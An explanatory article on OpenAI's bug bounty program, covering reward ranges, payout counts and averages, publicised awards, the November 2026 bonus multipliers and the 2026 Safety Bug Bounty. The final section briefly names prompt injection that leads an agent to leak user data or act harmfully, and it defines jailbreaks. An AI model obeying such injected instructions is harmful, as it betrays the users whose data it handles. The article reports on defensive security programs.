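Suppose a researcher notices that changing a number in a web address opens another customer's invoice. The researcher reports how to repeat this, and a reviewer tries to confirm it. If the reviewer succeeds, they give the flaw a priority rating, with P1 for critical flaws. Each rating has a range of possible rewards, and OpenAI sets the award according to the flaw's severity and impact. An invoice that shows a name and home address would justify a larger award than one that shows only an order number. According to HotHardware's *OpenAI's Top Bug Bounty Skyrockets To $100K For Security Vulnerabilities*, OpenAI has sole discretion over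 priority and impact but explains its reasons when it lowers a rating.

At the April 2023 launch, rewards ranged from $200 for minor flaws to $20,000 for "exceptional discoveries". Most researchers could expect much less than the maximum. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* gives a range of $200 to $6,500 for an individual flaw.

OpenAI excluded problems with what its models say, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), unless they had a direct, verifiable effect on the security of a covered service. Its reason was that model-safety problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This distinction is sensible, because a programmer can repair the invoice flaw by adding one permission check, but blocking one wording of a jailbreak leaves many others. OpenAI asked people to report model-safety problems on a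 separate form, and its researchers could use the reports to improve the models.

The confidentiality rule was more controversial. Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security, told TechTarget that it was "shortsighted" and that the public should know about risks a company chooses not to fix. Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'*, reported that OpenAI's security team could authorize publication, but that left the decision with the company whose flaw it was. Under its later *CVE assignment policy*, OpenAI (2025) lists flaws reported by outsiders in the standard public catalog of vulnerabilities, which partly answers the objection because other people can at least learn that a flaw existed.

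### The March 2025 increase

OpenAI reserved the new $100,000 maximum for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings" but did not define those words in its announcement. The phrase most naturally means that a flaw must be critical and also stand out from other critical flaws, perhaps because it exposes every user's chats instead of one person's. The higher maximum did not increase the reward for ordinary flaws.

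From March 26 to April 30, 2025, OpenAI ran a promotion that raised some ordinary rewards. It doubled the range for one class of access-control flaw, insecure direct object references (IDORs), from $200–$6,500 to $400–$13,000, according to Neowin's *OpenAI has just increased its bug bounty rewards five-fold to $100,000*. In an IDOR, such as the invoice flaw, a website looks up whatever record number a visitor supplies without checking whether that visitor may see the record. The promotion covered IDORs rated P1 to P3.

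IDORs were a reasonable choice for a company that stores private conversations and files for hundreds of millions of people. The reward range before the promotion matched the one TechTarget had reported two years earlier, which suggests that OpenAI had not raised its standard rewards since then.

### What the payout figures show

Bugcrowd displays a running count of the flaws OpenAI has rewarded. It stood at 14 a day after the launch, according to Pringle, and had reached 209 by the end of March 2025, according to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. The most recent figure, 417, is from Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*.

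Quinn's article is undated, but it describes a program as a few days old, and OpenAI launched that program on March 25, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* gave a count of 409 when it reported the same launch. The count of 417 therefore dates from late March or early April 2026.

| Date | Flaws rewarded since launch | Average award | Source |
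|---|---:|---:|---|
| April 12, 2023 | 14 | $1,287.50 | Pringle |
| March 31, 2025 | 209 | – | Abdullahi |
| Late March 2026 | 409 | – | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Late March or early April 2026 | 417 | $590.95 | Quinn |

OpenAI rewarded reports of 195 flaws in the nearly two years before the increase, or about 8 a month, and another 208 in the following year, or about 17 a month. The monthly rate roughly doubled, as one would expect if the larger maximum had attracted more researchers.

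But OpenAI also released new products that year, each with new code to examine, and researchers gained better AI tools for finding flaws. The promotion and news coverage may have raised the counts too. Isolating the effect of the higher maximum would require a comparison, such as with a similar company that hadn't changed its own. The counts also leave out how serious the flaws were and how many reports OpenAI rejected, so they can't show whether the program was finding more of the dangerous ones.

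The fall in the average award from $1,287.50 to $590.95 is just as hard to interpret. Both figures appear to be three-month averages, since the technology site htxt described the 2023 figure that way. But the earlier average covers very few awards. If it includes all 14, the awards totaled about $18,000, and more than a third of that came from a single award of $6,500. The other 13 averaged about $890, and Pringle reported that most awards were between $200 and $300. The drop is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had started paying less for the same kind of flaw.

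A higher maximum doesn't necessarily raise the typical award, because most flaws earn far less. It could even lower the average by attracting newcomers who report minor problems. If a program makes 40 awards averaging $1,000 and publicity then brings in 40 more averaging $200, the average drops to $600, even though nobody earns less than before.

If Bugcrowd's average includes every award, OpenAI did not pay anyone $100,000 in the first months of 2026. With one award that large, and even with every other award at only $200, OpenAI would have needed more than 250 awards in those three months to average $590.95, and it made only about 208 in the whole year.

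### Awards on the public record

OpenAI might have paid the maximum at another time without announcing it. The publicly known awards are much smaller, including some for serious flaws.

In September 2026, Kanchwala reported in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* that Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini had gained access to OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and an internal code repository. OpenAI paid them $6,500, the top of the ordinary range from 2023. The three had spent just under $3,000 on AI use, which left about $3,500 for their work.

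Researchers at Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a flaw that let them read private chats, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* (2026), an Italian news report. Adam Uzonyi, an independent researcher, received $2,000 after ChatGPT gave Uzonyi detailed information that had not come from Uzonyi's own account or uploads. According to *URGENT*, a write-up of the case, Uzonyi's report had a P1 rating, so even a critical flaw could earn a small fraction of the maximum.

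The three cases suggest that "exceptional and differentiated" was a very high bar. If access to employees' accounts and internal code earns $6,500, the $100,000 maximum is a poor guide to what a skilled researcher should expect. However, three cases are not a representative sample, and researchers who feel underpaid may be more likely to publicize their rewards.

### The November 2026 revision

OpenAI addressed this problem more directly at the start of November 2026, when it raised the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the midpoints of these ranges more than quadrupled on average. The average does not show how much each range rose, and OpenAI can still pay an amount near the bottom of a range.

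A critical flaw in a core product, such as ChatGPT, Codex or the API platform, can now earn a base bounty of up to $30,000. The base bounty is the payment before any bonus. For exceptional critical findings it still stops at $100,000, but three kinds of bonus can raise the total:

- a quality bonus for a clear report, ideally with a reliable demonstration that helps engineers isolate the flaw
- a loyalty bonus, with five tiers, for researchers who keep taking part
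- a priority bonus for flaws in areas OpenAI wants people to test, such as recently released features

Punto Informatico gives an example that draws on OpenAI's post *Rewarding defenders with bigger bug bounties*. A researcher finds an exceptional flaw in a new ChatGPT feature, writes an excellent report and holds the loyalty tier called 31337, an old hacker spelling of "elite". The article states the final payment, $171,925, and the first two multipliers, which bring the reward to $149,500. The loyalty multiplier is therefore 1.15 ($171,925 ÷ $149,500).

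| Step | Multiplier | Running total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base bounty | – | $100,000 |
| Recent feature | 1.30 | $130,000 |
| High-quality report | 1.15 | $149,500 |
| 31337 loyalty tier | 1.15 | $171,925 |

This produces the widely reported maximum of $172,000. Because the bonuses multiply the base, they add the most to awards for the most severe flaws. If the same multipliers apply to smaller awards, a $30,000 bounty would become about $51,600 and a $500 bounty about $860. A newcomer who finds an exceptional flaw in an older feature and writes an adequate report would receive no more than the $100,000 available since 2025.

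OpenAI also applied the new ranges to reports still awaiting an award. It promised to pay the difference on bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days. The $6,500 award reported in mid-September was too early to qualify.

The revision is more likely than the 2025 increase to raise what researchers typically earn, because it changes the rewards for flaws they regularly find. It may also reflect that flaws are becoming harder to find. In an effort called Defense Factory, OpenAI's engineers now use its models to find and reproduce flaws and test fixes. OpenAI said in *Preparing our next security sprint to harden OpenAI*, published on November 2, 2026, that researchers from the security startup Cathedral would also use its models to test its defenses. If these efforts catch the easier flaws first, outsiders will need longer to find the rest, and the old rewards would have given them little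 reason to try.

### The Safety Bug Bounty

On March 25, 2026, OpenAI opened a separate program for harmful AI behavior and abuse that do not count as conventional security flaws (*Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, OpenAI, 2026). It covers prompt injection that makes an agent leak a user's data or take a harmful action, provided the attack works at least half the time. It also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to evade account bans or controls on automated use. Ordinary jailbreaks remain excluded, though OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The top reward is $7,500, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that it requires a severe, consistently reproducible problem and clear steps for reducing it. These conditions follow much of OpenAI's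 2023 reasoning by favoring problems that engineers can reproduce and fix. Staff can transfer a report submitted to the wrong program. Quinn found two rewarded reports, averaging $500, in the program's first few days. The low maximum is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's emphasis on agent security, because an agent that sends a user's bank statements to a stranger can do as much harm as a stolen password.
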